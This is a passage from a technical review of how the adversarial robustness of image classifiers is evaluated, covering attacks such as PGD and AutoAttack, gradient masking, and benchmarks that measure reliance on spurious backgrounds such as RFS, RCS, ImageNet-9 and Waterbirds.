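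Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy avoids this problem, but such pairs can be hard to find. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with models that had no adversarial training. On average, the robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than standard models of the same or a similar design, depending on the dataset and norm. Against the best standard model for each dataset, the average deficit was 7.7 to 29.5 points. Part of this second gap comes from the best models' better designs, so a comparison of training methods should also hold the design fixed.

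### When a weak attack flatters a network

Escaping the floor by weakening the attack instead of shrinking the budget makes the test unfair in the opposite direction, because a network can survive the single-step FGSM and still be easy to fool with PGD. A smaller budget makes the requirement easier to meet, whereas a weaker attack leaves the requirement the same and makes violations harder to find. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody should use FGSM as the only attack. Hesse and colleagues combined it with PGD and checked their measure against a stronger set of attacks, which led to very similar conclusions.

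Even PGD can fail if the gradient doesn't show where the errors are, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a network rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 4 before classifying the image. A very small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of three grey levels is enough to alter the rounded value, and an attacker who may change each pixel by up to eight levels can do that easily. The remedy is to keep the rounding when computing the network's answers but ignore it when computing gradients.

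Masking can also arise by accident. If a network is extremely confident, its loss may be so close to zero that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A training method that only makes a network's scores larger could then appear to make the network more robust. Methods aimed at spurious features are particularly at risk, because their developers may have no experience testing against attacks.

Maximising the loss can fail as an attack even when the gradients work. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause an error. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with probability 0.40 and gives two rivals 0.30 each. The usual loss, −log of the true class's probability, is 0.92, and the classifier's answer is still right. Another perturbation leaves the true class with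 0.45 and gives one rival 0.50. The loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attack that only maximises the loss would choose the first perturbation, which causes no error.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to avoid common mistakes without requiring the tester to choose any settings. Their *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* combines two improved versions of PGD with two existing attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Images that survive one attack go on to the next. One of the PGD versions replaces the usual loss with a ratio based on the network's raw scores:

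(true class's score − best rival's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The attack tries to make this ratio negative. If the scores are 10, 7 and 4 and the correct class has the highest, the ratio is (10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = 0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at 0.5, so a network cannot appear robust just because its scores are large. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than reported in all cases but one, often by more than 10 per cent. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

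Attacks are best combined image by image, counting an image as robust only if no attack fools the network on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another on images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 50 per cent under each attack alone, but only images 9 and 10 are classified correctly under both, so robust accuracy is at most 20 per cent.

A fixed set of attacks may still fail against an unusual network. Carlini and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of how the particular network works. They also list checks that can reveal a faulty test, including these:

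| What the tester should find | Why |
|---|---|
| PGD succeeds more often than FGSM | Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step |
| A larger budget never reduces the attacker's success | It permits every smaller change as well |
| Accuracy falls to guessing at a very large budget | With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey |
| Doubling the number of steps brings no more successes | Otherwise the search stopped too early |
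| Attacks with gradients beat attacks without them | Otherwise the gradients are probably misleading |
| Attacks on a randomised network succeed once the randomness is fixed | Otherwise the attack itself is probably faulty |

Carlini and colleagues stress that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences do not meet every item.

### A defence that AutoAttack overrated

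In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. The network receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Extra classifiers predict the class from several of its internal layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores, which is meant to stop any one layer from dominating. The paper reported robust accuracy at 8/255 of 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Attacks on the network also produced patterns that people could recognise as the target class, which many researchers associate with robust networks.

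In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained networks with the released code and attacked them on 100 test images. From PGD down, each row adds something to the row above.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
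| Perturbations made for a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The noise and CrossMax had masked the gradients. Plots of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the randomness. They also tested the original attack with a check that anyone could have run before publication. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found one only 60 per cent of the time.

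Fort found that a coding error in an earlier version of the retest allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. The figures in the table come from the corrected attack. The final accuracy is still above the zero typical of standard networks, but it is an upper limit because a better attack might lower it further.

### The current leaderboard

RobustBench uses AutoAttack for every model and accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially where AutoAttack's own warnings suggest that a score is too high. Its ranking uses the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. The most recent entries in its CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 date from 2024:

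| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place: adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place: MeanSparse, which modifies an adversarially trained network | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
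| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse lost first place under adaptive attacks, although Bunzel still lists it as the most robust model. The Stable Neural ODE model lost seven points when tested with perturbations made for the network it was based on. Four other entries proposed as defences score less than 2 per cent, hardly better than standard training. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy is 42.66 per cent, from a model with 75.22 per cent clean accuracy, according to RobustBench.

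### Which perturbations people notice

The budget of 8/255 is meant to keep changes small enough that a picture still looks the same. Redgrave and Czajka tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each person saw ten bird photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and had to decide whether each of the 50 images had been perturbed.

People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They noticed most of the attacks at 4/255 and more than 80 per cent of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations deserve more attention, because a human operator could spot the larger ones.

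The participants had seen examples of perturbed images and knew what to look for, so people who are not expecting an attack would probably notice less. The photographs were also seven times as wide as CIFAR-10 images, so the result may not carry over to CIFAR-10. More importantly, people who notice some grain in a picture can still recognise the bird. The study is good evidence that 8/255 is too large a budget for attacks that must go unnoticed, but it does not count against using 8/255 to test whether a classifier still gives the right answer on images that people can recognise.

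In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues trained a simple detector to recognise attacked images from the frequency patterns inside a CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack at 8/255 always fooled the classifier, but only 0.33 per cent of its images also escaped the detector. For an older attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change, the figure was about 41 per cent. Neither attack tried to fool the detector, as an attacker who knew about it would, so these figures probably exaggerate the protection it gives.

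### Choosing a test for a purpose

**Security.** The budget should reflect what a real attacker could do, and the test should include the strongest adaptive attack available. A score of zero for a standard network is then a fair result. Clean accuracy matters too, because most pictures may never come under attack. If attackers alter a share q of the images, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

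On these figures, the top model on RobustBench does better than the leaderboard's standard network once q exceeds about 1.5 per cent. The threshold rises to about 7 per cent against the best standard model in Bunzel's comparison, which has 99.5 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, if that model's robust accuracy is zero. Both calculations treat all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are in security.

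To compare training methods fairly, the tester should use networks with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy, and plot accuracy against perturbation size, starting well below one grey level. The test should include at least one kind of perturbation that none of the methods used in training. The attack should also be adapted to each network, because otherwise the method that most obscures its gradients will appear the most robust. Some methods for reducing reliance on spurious features use masks or group labels that the other methods don't have, and changing the attack can't correct for that advantage.

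Small perturbation budgets and median distances are the most useful measures for diagnosing which features a network has learned, even if no attacker could exploit changes of a fraction of a grey level. They measure how close the network is to an error, but not whether faint texture in a ship's hull or in the water is responsible.

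## Measuring reliance by adding noise to the object or the background

Researchers have added random noise to either a ship's hull or the water around it in images to find out which a network depends on more. If noise on the water causes more errors than the same noise on the hull, the network seems to depend more on the water.

### From two accuracies to one score

The method needs a mask m for each image, equal to 1 on the background and 0 on the object. For every pixel value, the experimenter draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If n is the list of these numbers, the two noisy versions of an image x are:

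Noise on the background: x + m ⊙ n

Noise on the object: x + (1 − m) ⊙ n

Values that leave the range from 0 to 1 go back to the nearest limit, and the network labels both versions of every test image. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, combine the two accuracies into a score called relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

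Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), and ā is their average. A network with an accuracy of 0.8 with background noise and 0.6 with object noise has an average of 0.7, so its RFS is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. The score is negative if background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies, given their average. With an average of 70 per cent, they can be at most 60 points apart, at 100 and 40. Without this correction, a network that tolerates noise well would always seem unaffected by where the noise falls. Suppose another network scores 98 and 94 per cent. Its gap is 4 points, but an average of 96 per cent allows at most 8, so its RFS is 0.5.

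When every pixel gets the same amount of noise, the larger region gets more noise in total. If the background has four times as many pixels as the object, its noise has twice the ℓ2 norm. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with noise of equal ℓ2 norm in both regions and found nearly identical trends.

### RIVAL10: masks drawn by hand

The RFS experiments used RIVAL10, a dataset that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues built from about 26,000 ImageNet photographs. It has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, each made from two ImageNet classes, such as ocean liners and container ships for the ship class. Crowd workers outlined the object in each photograph, recorded which of 18 attributes it had, such as wheels, wings or floppy ears, and marked where those attributes appeared.

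To test a pretrained network, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes. Every network then had clean accuracy above 90 per cent. For each of about 5,000 test images, they drew the noise ten times at each of seven levels, from σ = 30/255 to 210/255, for a total of about 350,000 trials per network.

ResNets with ℓ2 adversarial training had the lowest RFS of any group, far below ordinary ResNets. SimCLR ResNets, which are trained without labels to match different versions of the same picture, had the next lowest. These two groups also lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the whole background with grey.

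Sensitivity also varied by class. Many of the networks tested were often more sensitive to noise around ships and birds than to noise on them. Heatmaps suggested that the networks were using water and coasts to recognize ships, and twigs and branches to recognize birds.

However, the heatmaps overlapped with the outlined objects to a similar degree, on average, in all groups of networks, including those with very different RFS. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues conclude that heatmaps may not fully show what a network is sensitive to. A heatmap shows where a network finds evidence for a class, while the noise test shows how easily noise can destroy that evidence. Two networks could use the hull and the water in the same proportions and still differ in RFS if one recognizes the hull from details that noise wipes out.

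### Salient ImageNet: masks taken from a network

Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet takes its masks from units in the last internal layer of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. For each class, Singla and Feizi chose the five units that contribute most to the class's score, and five crowd workers voted on whether each unit was core or spurious. Each unit's activation maps then served as masks for the 65 training images from that class that activate the unit most.

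The soft masks have values between 0 and 1 that scale the noise. Singla and Feizi used noise instead of black patches because the networks had never seen black patches in training, so the patches might cause errors just by making the picture look strange. For the class "drake", noise on any one spurious feature, such as water, lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one core feature lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Over all 232 classes, noise on spurious features lowered the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on core features did.

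Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) point out in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* that this overall comparison was unreliable because it used different images for the two kinds of noise, and the core and spurious masks could overlap. Their larger version of the dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 4,370 class-unit pairs to be core and 630 to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature.

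Singla and colleagues merged the core masks for each image and treated everything outside the merged mask as non-core. Because the masks often missed parts of the object, they widened the masks by up to 30 pixels in every direction. In an image 224 pixels wide, this can make a strip of water beside the hull count as core.

Relative core sensitivity (RCS) applies the RFS formula to these two regions, with a single noise level of σ = 0.25. The networks keep their original 1,000 classes, so they need no new final layer. Singla and colleagues tested 42 networks on 226,946 images. The table shows eight of the networks.

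| Network | Clean accuracy | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 85.4% | 78.7% | 48.2% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, ℓ2 budget 1 | 86.4% | 75.4% | 39.1% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, ℓ2 budget 3 | 80.8% | 72.8% | 48.0% | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, ℓ2 budget 1 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 |
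| ResNet-50, adversarial, ℓ2 budget 3 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 0.20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |

Singla and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The two networks with a budget of 3 account for the whole drop, since those with a budget of 1 scored slightly higher than their standard counterparts. Standard networks also differ widely from one another, with ResNet-34 scoring 0.57, 0.15 more than ResNet-18.

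### Training budget and norm

The effect of the training budget differed between the two datasets. On RIVAL10, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that ResNets trained with budgets of 1 and 3 had similar RFS, both far below that of standard ResNets. On Salient ImageNet-1M, only the budget of 3 made a difference to RFS.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, whose theory predicts that reliance on spurious features grows with the budget, tested more networks on both datasets. They used twenty adversarially trained networks, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Both RFS and RCS fell as the ℓ2 budget rose. This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons, which had only two budgets each. RFS and RCS were also lower after ℓ2 training at a budget of 3 in five other network designs.

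ℓ∞ training lowered RFS but not RCS, which is harder to explain. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet-1M. In their theory, ℓ∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only when their scale is large. The dataset's images are more varied and its classes much finer, so a smaller change to a background might be enough to suggest a wrong class.

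The new final layer in the RIVAL10 tests is another possible explanation. Open sea is strong evidence that a picture shows a ship rather than a dog, but it doesn't help distinguish an ocean liner from a container ship. The background is therefore more useful to a final layer trained on ten broad classes than to one trained on 1,000 narrow classes. The two tests also use different masks and noise levels. Testing the RIVAL10 photographs with the networks' original 1,000 classes would show how much the broad classes matter.

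### Lower accuracy or more reliance on the background?

The RFS formula assumes that a network could reach 100 per cent accuracy under noise, but few networks come close to that even without noise. A network with low clean accuracy can show only a smaller gap between its accuracy with noise on the object and with noise on the background, and this alone lowers its score. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so this could account for part of its effect on RFS.

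The figures that Singla and colleagues published make it possible to check. If clean accuracy replaces 100 per cent as the ceiling, the scores become:

| Network | Standard | ℓ2 budget 1 | ℓ2 budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RCS as published | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy as the ceiling | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50, RCS as published | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, clean accuracy as the ceiling | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

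With the alternative ceiling, adversarial training still lowers the score of ResNet-18 but raises that of ResNet-50. This ceiling also has a flaw, because noise outside the core made a few networks slightly more accurate, so their scores can exceed 1. Even so, a result whose direction depends on the choice of ceiling is weak evidence about any single network.

Lost accuracy cannot fully explain the lower RCS, however. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks lose similar amounts of clean accuracy. ResNet-50 falls from 75.8 per cent on ImageNet to 56.1 per cent at the largest ℓ2 budget and 54.5 per cent at the largest ℓ∞ budget. If lost accuracy were the only cause, ℓ∞ training should have lowered RCS too. The ceiling also matters less on RIVAL10, where the ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 had a clean accuracy of 93.8 per cent and the standard one 99.1 per cent.

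Adversarial training also makes core features more resistant to noise, which can lower RFS even if the network uses the background no more than before. For example, two networks might both classify every unaltered picture correctly and lose 10 percentage points of accuracy when noise is added to the background. One recognises ships by fine detail on the hull and loses 50 points when the noise is on the object. The other uses the outline of the hull and loses 20, so its RFS is lower.

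| Invented network | Noise on the background | Noise on the object | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on fine detail | 90% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Relies on the outline | 90% | 80% | 0.33 |

The second network has half the RFS of the first, although background noise harms both equally. Adversarial training moves networks in this direction, away from fine patterns and towards ones that survive perturbation. Dividing by the largest possible gap corrects for a network's overall tolerance of noise, but not for a change in tolerance that affects the object more than the background. The ResNet-50 figures fit this explanation. After adversarial training with a budget of 3, noise on the core lowered the network's accuracy by 25.7 points instead of 34.6, and noise outside the core lowered it by 5.1 points instead of 7.8.

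### Do transformers rely more on the background?

Transformers averaged an RCS of 0.23 on Salient ImageNet-1M, compared with 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNets, which slide small filters across the image. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features. On RIVAL10, however, transformers sometimes had lower RFS than ResNets at low noise levels, but their RFS rose with the noise while that of ResNets stayed about the same. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention away from the background as the image gets noisier.

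The different noise levels may explain much of the disagreement. Singla and colleagues used only σ = 0.25, close to the second-lowest of the seven levels in the RIVAL10 tests. At that level, noise barely affected many of the transformers. DeiT-S lost 1.6 points of accuracy from noise outside the core and 6.0 points from noise on it. With clean accuracy as the ceiling, its score is 0.57, slightly below the 0.63 of a standard ResNet-50. A test at higher noise levels could give a different ranking.

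Training methods also differ between the two kinds of network. Many transformers are trained on heavily altered images, and both groups of researchers suspect that these alterations make the networks depend more on backgrounds. DeiT transformers, which are trained this way to make up for having less data, had much lower RFS on RIVAL10 than the original ViT design. A transformer and a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, both had an RCS of 0.34. A ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues trained without such alterations, as a baseline for their own training method, had an RCS of 0.62. Its training data, unlike the pretrained ResNet-50's, did not include the test images, so the altered images may not account for the whole difference.

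CLIP transformers had the lowest RCS, averaging 0.13. CLIP classified the images by comparing them with captions, without training on ImageNet labels. The test images of Salient ImageNet-1M come from ImageNet's training set, so most of the other networks had already been trained on them. This raises their clean accuracy and may also help them recognise an object under noise. Using clean accuracy as the ceiling raises the score of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 0.14 to 0.42, which is still the lowest of the eight networks in the table above.

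### What noise does and does not disturb

Singla and colleagues assume that adding noise to a region should not affect a network that does not use the region's content. But noise adds content of its own. A network might ignore water when recognising ships, yet misclassify a ship if the noise added to the water resembles gravel or fur. The error would show that the network responds to the background, but not that it had used the water to recognise ships.

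Research on removing parts of images has found similar problems. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) argues that blacking out pixels biases a network's predictions, and that convolutional networks cannot avoid this because they need a complete image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) makes the same objection to filling the removed regions with noise or blur. A transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so an experimenter can leave out the background patches without replacing them. This gives a cleaner test for transformers, but experimenters cannot use it to compare them with ResNets.

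Conversely, noise may leave a spurious feature intact. Singla and Feizi chose σ = 0.25 because the image content remains visible at that level, so noisy sea still looks like sea. A network that recognises sea by its colour and extent could label ships almost entirely by the water and lose little accuracy when the water is noisy. A small loss of accuracy from background noise therefore does not show that a network ignores the background. This matters particularly for adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training favours features that survive perturbation.

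Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack. Two networks with the same RFS could differ greatly in their robustness to an attacker who can change only the background, as in Heo and colleagues' definition.

### Masks and the features they miss

All the masks in Salient ImageNet depend on what one adversarially trained network responds to. If a standard network uses part of an object that this network ignores, that part can fall outside the core mask. Any accuracy the standard network lost from noise there would be counted as reliance on the background, even though it was using the object. This bias should favour adversarially trained networks, because the core masks mark the regions that matter most to a network like them, so it cannot easily explain why ℓ2 training lowers RCS. RIVAL10's masks are hand-drawn, so its results do not have this problem.

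In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object that single units are poor detectors of spurious features. A ResNet-50 has only 2,048 units in its last internal layer for 1,000 classes, so some units count as core for one class and spurious for another. The top five units for a class also often pick out similar pictures. For the class "hummingbird", none of the five detected the bird feeder, which Neuhaus and colleagues found by looking at combinations of units. They add that noise tests need accurate masks and don't show whether a feature is harmful, meaning that it can trigger the label when the object is absent.

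Their alternative uses real photographs that show the spurious feature but not the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. The score is the chance that a network gives a picture of a hummingbird a higher probability of "hummingbird" than it gives one of these photographs. A network that always tells the two apart scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5. Averaged over 100 classes, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.63 and 0.65, while three standard networks trained on the same ImageNet images scored between 0.80 and 0.88.

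This supports the RIVAL10 result without using noise, but the comparison is uneven. The three standard networks have newer designs and at least 23 points more clean accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues also used one of the two adversarially trained networks to find the photographs, and kept only those that fooled at least two of a group of four networks that included this one.

Object size complicates comparisons between classes. *Corner Cases*, a 2025 study of ImageNet networks, found that a larger core feature made a network ignore misleading cues in the surroundings. A class may therefore have a low RFS because its objects are small, even if its typical background is no more informative than that of other classes.

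Researchers still use the Salient ImageNet masks, but with more checks. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses separate detection models to find each spurious feature again and keeps only regions that agree well enough with the original mask. It also discards masks that cover too much of the image.

### Newer models and tests without noise

Studies of recent models that answer questions about images tend to compare photographs with and without a cue. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) note that the method behind Salient ImageNet found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes. They asked a language model to suggest cues for each object and used an object detector to sort real photographs by how clearly each cue appeared. They then asked five models whether the object was in the picture.

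On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0 per cent of photographs with the strongest cue and 67.6 per cent of those without it. Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96 per cent of the time in street scenes and 83 per cent in unusual places such as warehouses. Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest effect for each object, so these gaps are larger than typical. They also warn that their results cannot be used to rank models.

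In a further test, they left out the patches that showed the object. The models still often classified the object as present, so the surroundings alone could be enough to produce that answer. Adding noise to the object would have given less clear evidence of this, because the object would have remained partly visible.

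## Tests with changed backgrounds and textures

Replacing a background such as sea is a more direct test of whether a network relies on it than adding noise, because noisy sea still looks like sea. Researchers have pasted objects onto new backgrounds and photographed them in unusual places. Others have kept an object's shape and changed its texture. Adversarially trained networks tend to do worse than standard ones when the background changes, especially after ℓ2 training, but better on most tests that remove texture.

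### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built ImageNet-9 by grouping ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They used an algorithm to cut the object out of each photograph, removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand, and pasted the objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class, so a fish might appear in different water. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a photograph of a random class, so a fish might appear on grass.

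The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Pasting leaves unnatural edges in both versions, so the subtraction removes most of their effect. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3 per cent on Mixed-Same and 76.3 per cent on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points. One trained only on photographs from the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points.

One possible reason ℓ∞ training lowered RFS but not RCS is that broad classes could make backgrounds more useful. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the same photographs with either nine or 144 classes. The narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, so class breadth probably explains little of the difference between the RFS and RCS results.

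Averaging results over random backgrounds understates how much a well-chosen background can mislead a classifier. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5 per cent of objects had at least one background that made a standard network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network label 52 per cent of non-insect objects as insects. This is a worst-case test, like an adversarial attack, but the attacker chooses among real backgrounds instead of making small changes to pixels.

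The worst case is so much worse than the average partly because the attacker can try many backgrounds. If each of 2,000 backgrounds independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling a network on a given object, at least one would work for 86 per cent of objects. A network can therefore have a small background gap and still be easy to fool with a chosen background.

### Waterbirds, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

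Three other tests change different things:

| Test | What changes | Does the usual background still go with the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto land or water | In half of the test images |
| ObjectNet | New photographs of household objects | Often not |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions over the whole picture | Yes |

In Waterbirds, the network has to tell land birds from water birds, and 95 per cent of the training birds appear on the matching background. The gap is the network's accuracy on birds with the matching background minus its accuracy on birds with the wrong one.

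The ObjectNet images are real photographs, not objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Workers photographed objects in their own homes, varying the background, the viewpoint and the object's rotation. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, alters the object and background alike but keeps objects in their usual settings, such as ships on water. Comparing a network's results on ImageNet-C with its results on changed backgrounds can therefore help show whether it is sensitive to backgrounds in particular or to any change in the picture.

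### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues ran all these tests on the twenty ResNets whose RFS and RCS they had measured, and compared each ResNet with a standard network of the same design.

| Test | ℓ2 networks with a larger gap than the standard network | ℓ∞ networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

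When random backgrounds replaced backgrounds from the same class, the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 9.7 per cent for the standard ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than standard networks did, but on ImageNet-C all the networks kept roughly the same share. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less robust to natural changes specifically when those changes break a spurious correlation.

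The ℓ∞ results on the two pasted datasets are about what one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect. The ℓ2 results are much stronger, although the ten comparisons are not independent, because the five for each design share a standard network and an unusually small gap in that network would affect them all. The gaps grew almost steadily as the budget rose, which is better evidence than the ten comparisons.

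Moayeri and colleagues found similar patterns in other network designs. In a wider version of ResNet-50, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 5 made the background gap on ImageNet-9 50% larger than in the standard network. But some of the wider networks had smaller gaps after adversarial training, particularly with ℓ∞ attacks. Lower accuracy may explain some of these cases, because it leaves less room for a gap.

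*Noise or Signal* had already reported a weaker version of the result. Xiao and colleagues tried adversarial training, among other methods, to reduce the background gap, and it did not help.

### Less accurate networks have larger gaps anyway

Lower accuracy can also widen a gap. A network that cannot recognise a bird from its body is more likely to rely on the branches behind it. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate standard networks generally depended less on backgrounds. The last column below divides each gap by accuracy on Mixed-Same.

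| Standard network | ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 19.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 7.3% |

MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, was not adversarially trained. Its relative drop is nevertheless slightly larger than the 18.9 per cent drop of the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, which has an ImageNet accuracy of only 56.1 per cent. A large drop therefore does not show that a model was adversarially trained.

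Accuracy does not fully explain the gaps either. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but one has twice the gap of the other. Moayeri and colleagues' ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks also had similar clean accuracy at corresponding budgets, yet only the ℓ2 networks had consistently larger gaps. The study did not include the best control, which would be a network with the same design and standard training, stopped early so that its clean accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained one.

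It may not matter to users whether adversarial training strengthens background cues or weakens object recognition, because the classifier gets the same pictures wrong either way. But the two problems could need different remedies. If weak object recognition is the problem, a larger network or more training data might solve it without changing how the network treats backgrounds.

### The final layer in the Waterbirds test

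For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet networks fixed and trained only a new final layer to separate waterbirds from landbirds. This preserves the features that adversarial training produced, but the final layer learns how to weight them from images in which the background matches the kind of bird 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose adversarial training has removed fine feather detail from a network's features and left outlines and broad areas of colour. A new layer trained on these features will probably rely on the background, since water and land are easy to tell apart and nearly always indicate the right answer. If the background in the training images had been unrelated to the type of bird, the layer might have learned to recognise birds by their outlines from the same features.

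The larger gaps therefore show that the background is easier to use relative to the bird in these networks' features, but not that the networks depended on backgrounds when classifying ImageNet photographs. Moayeri and colleagues cite research in which standard networks had learned core features even when they favoured spurious ones, and retraining on data without the spurious feature greatly reduced the problem. Training a second final layer on a balanced set would have shown how much of the Waterbirds gap comes from the features.

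### What ObjectNet and ImageNet-C can separate

Dividing ObjectNet accuracy by ImageNet accuracy is meant to correct for the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. The correction works only if the two accuracies are proportional. Suppose every network scored 40 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. A network with 76 per cent on ImageNet would score 36 and keep 47 per cent of its accuracy, while one with 56 per cent would score 16 and keep only 29 per cent. The less accurate network would appear less robust even though both had lost 40 points.

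Taori and colleagues' effective robustness avoids this problem because it does not assume a fixed ratio. A simpler check would be to compare networks with similar clean accuracy, such as the standard ResNet-18 (69.8 per cent on ImageNet) and the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 1 (70.4 per cent), although they differ in depth.

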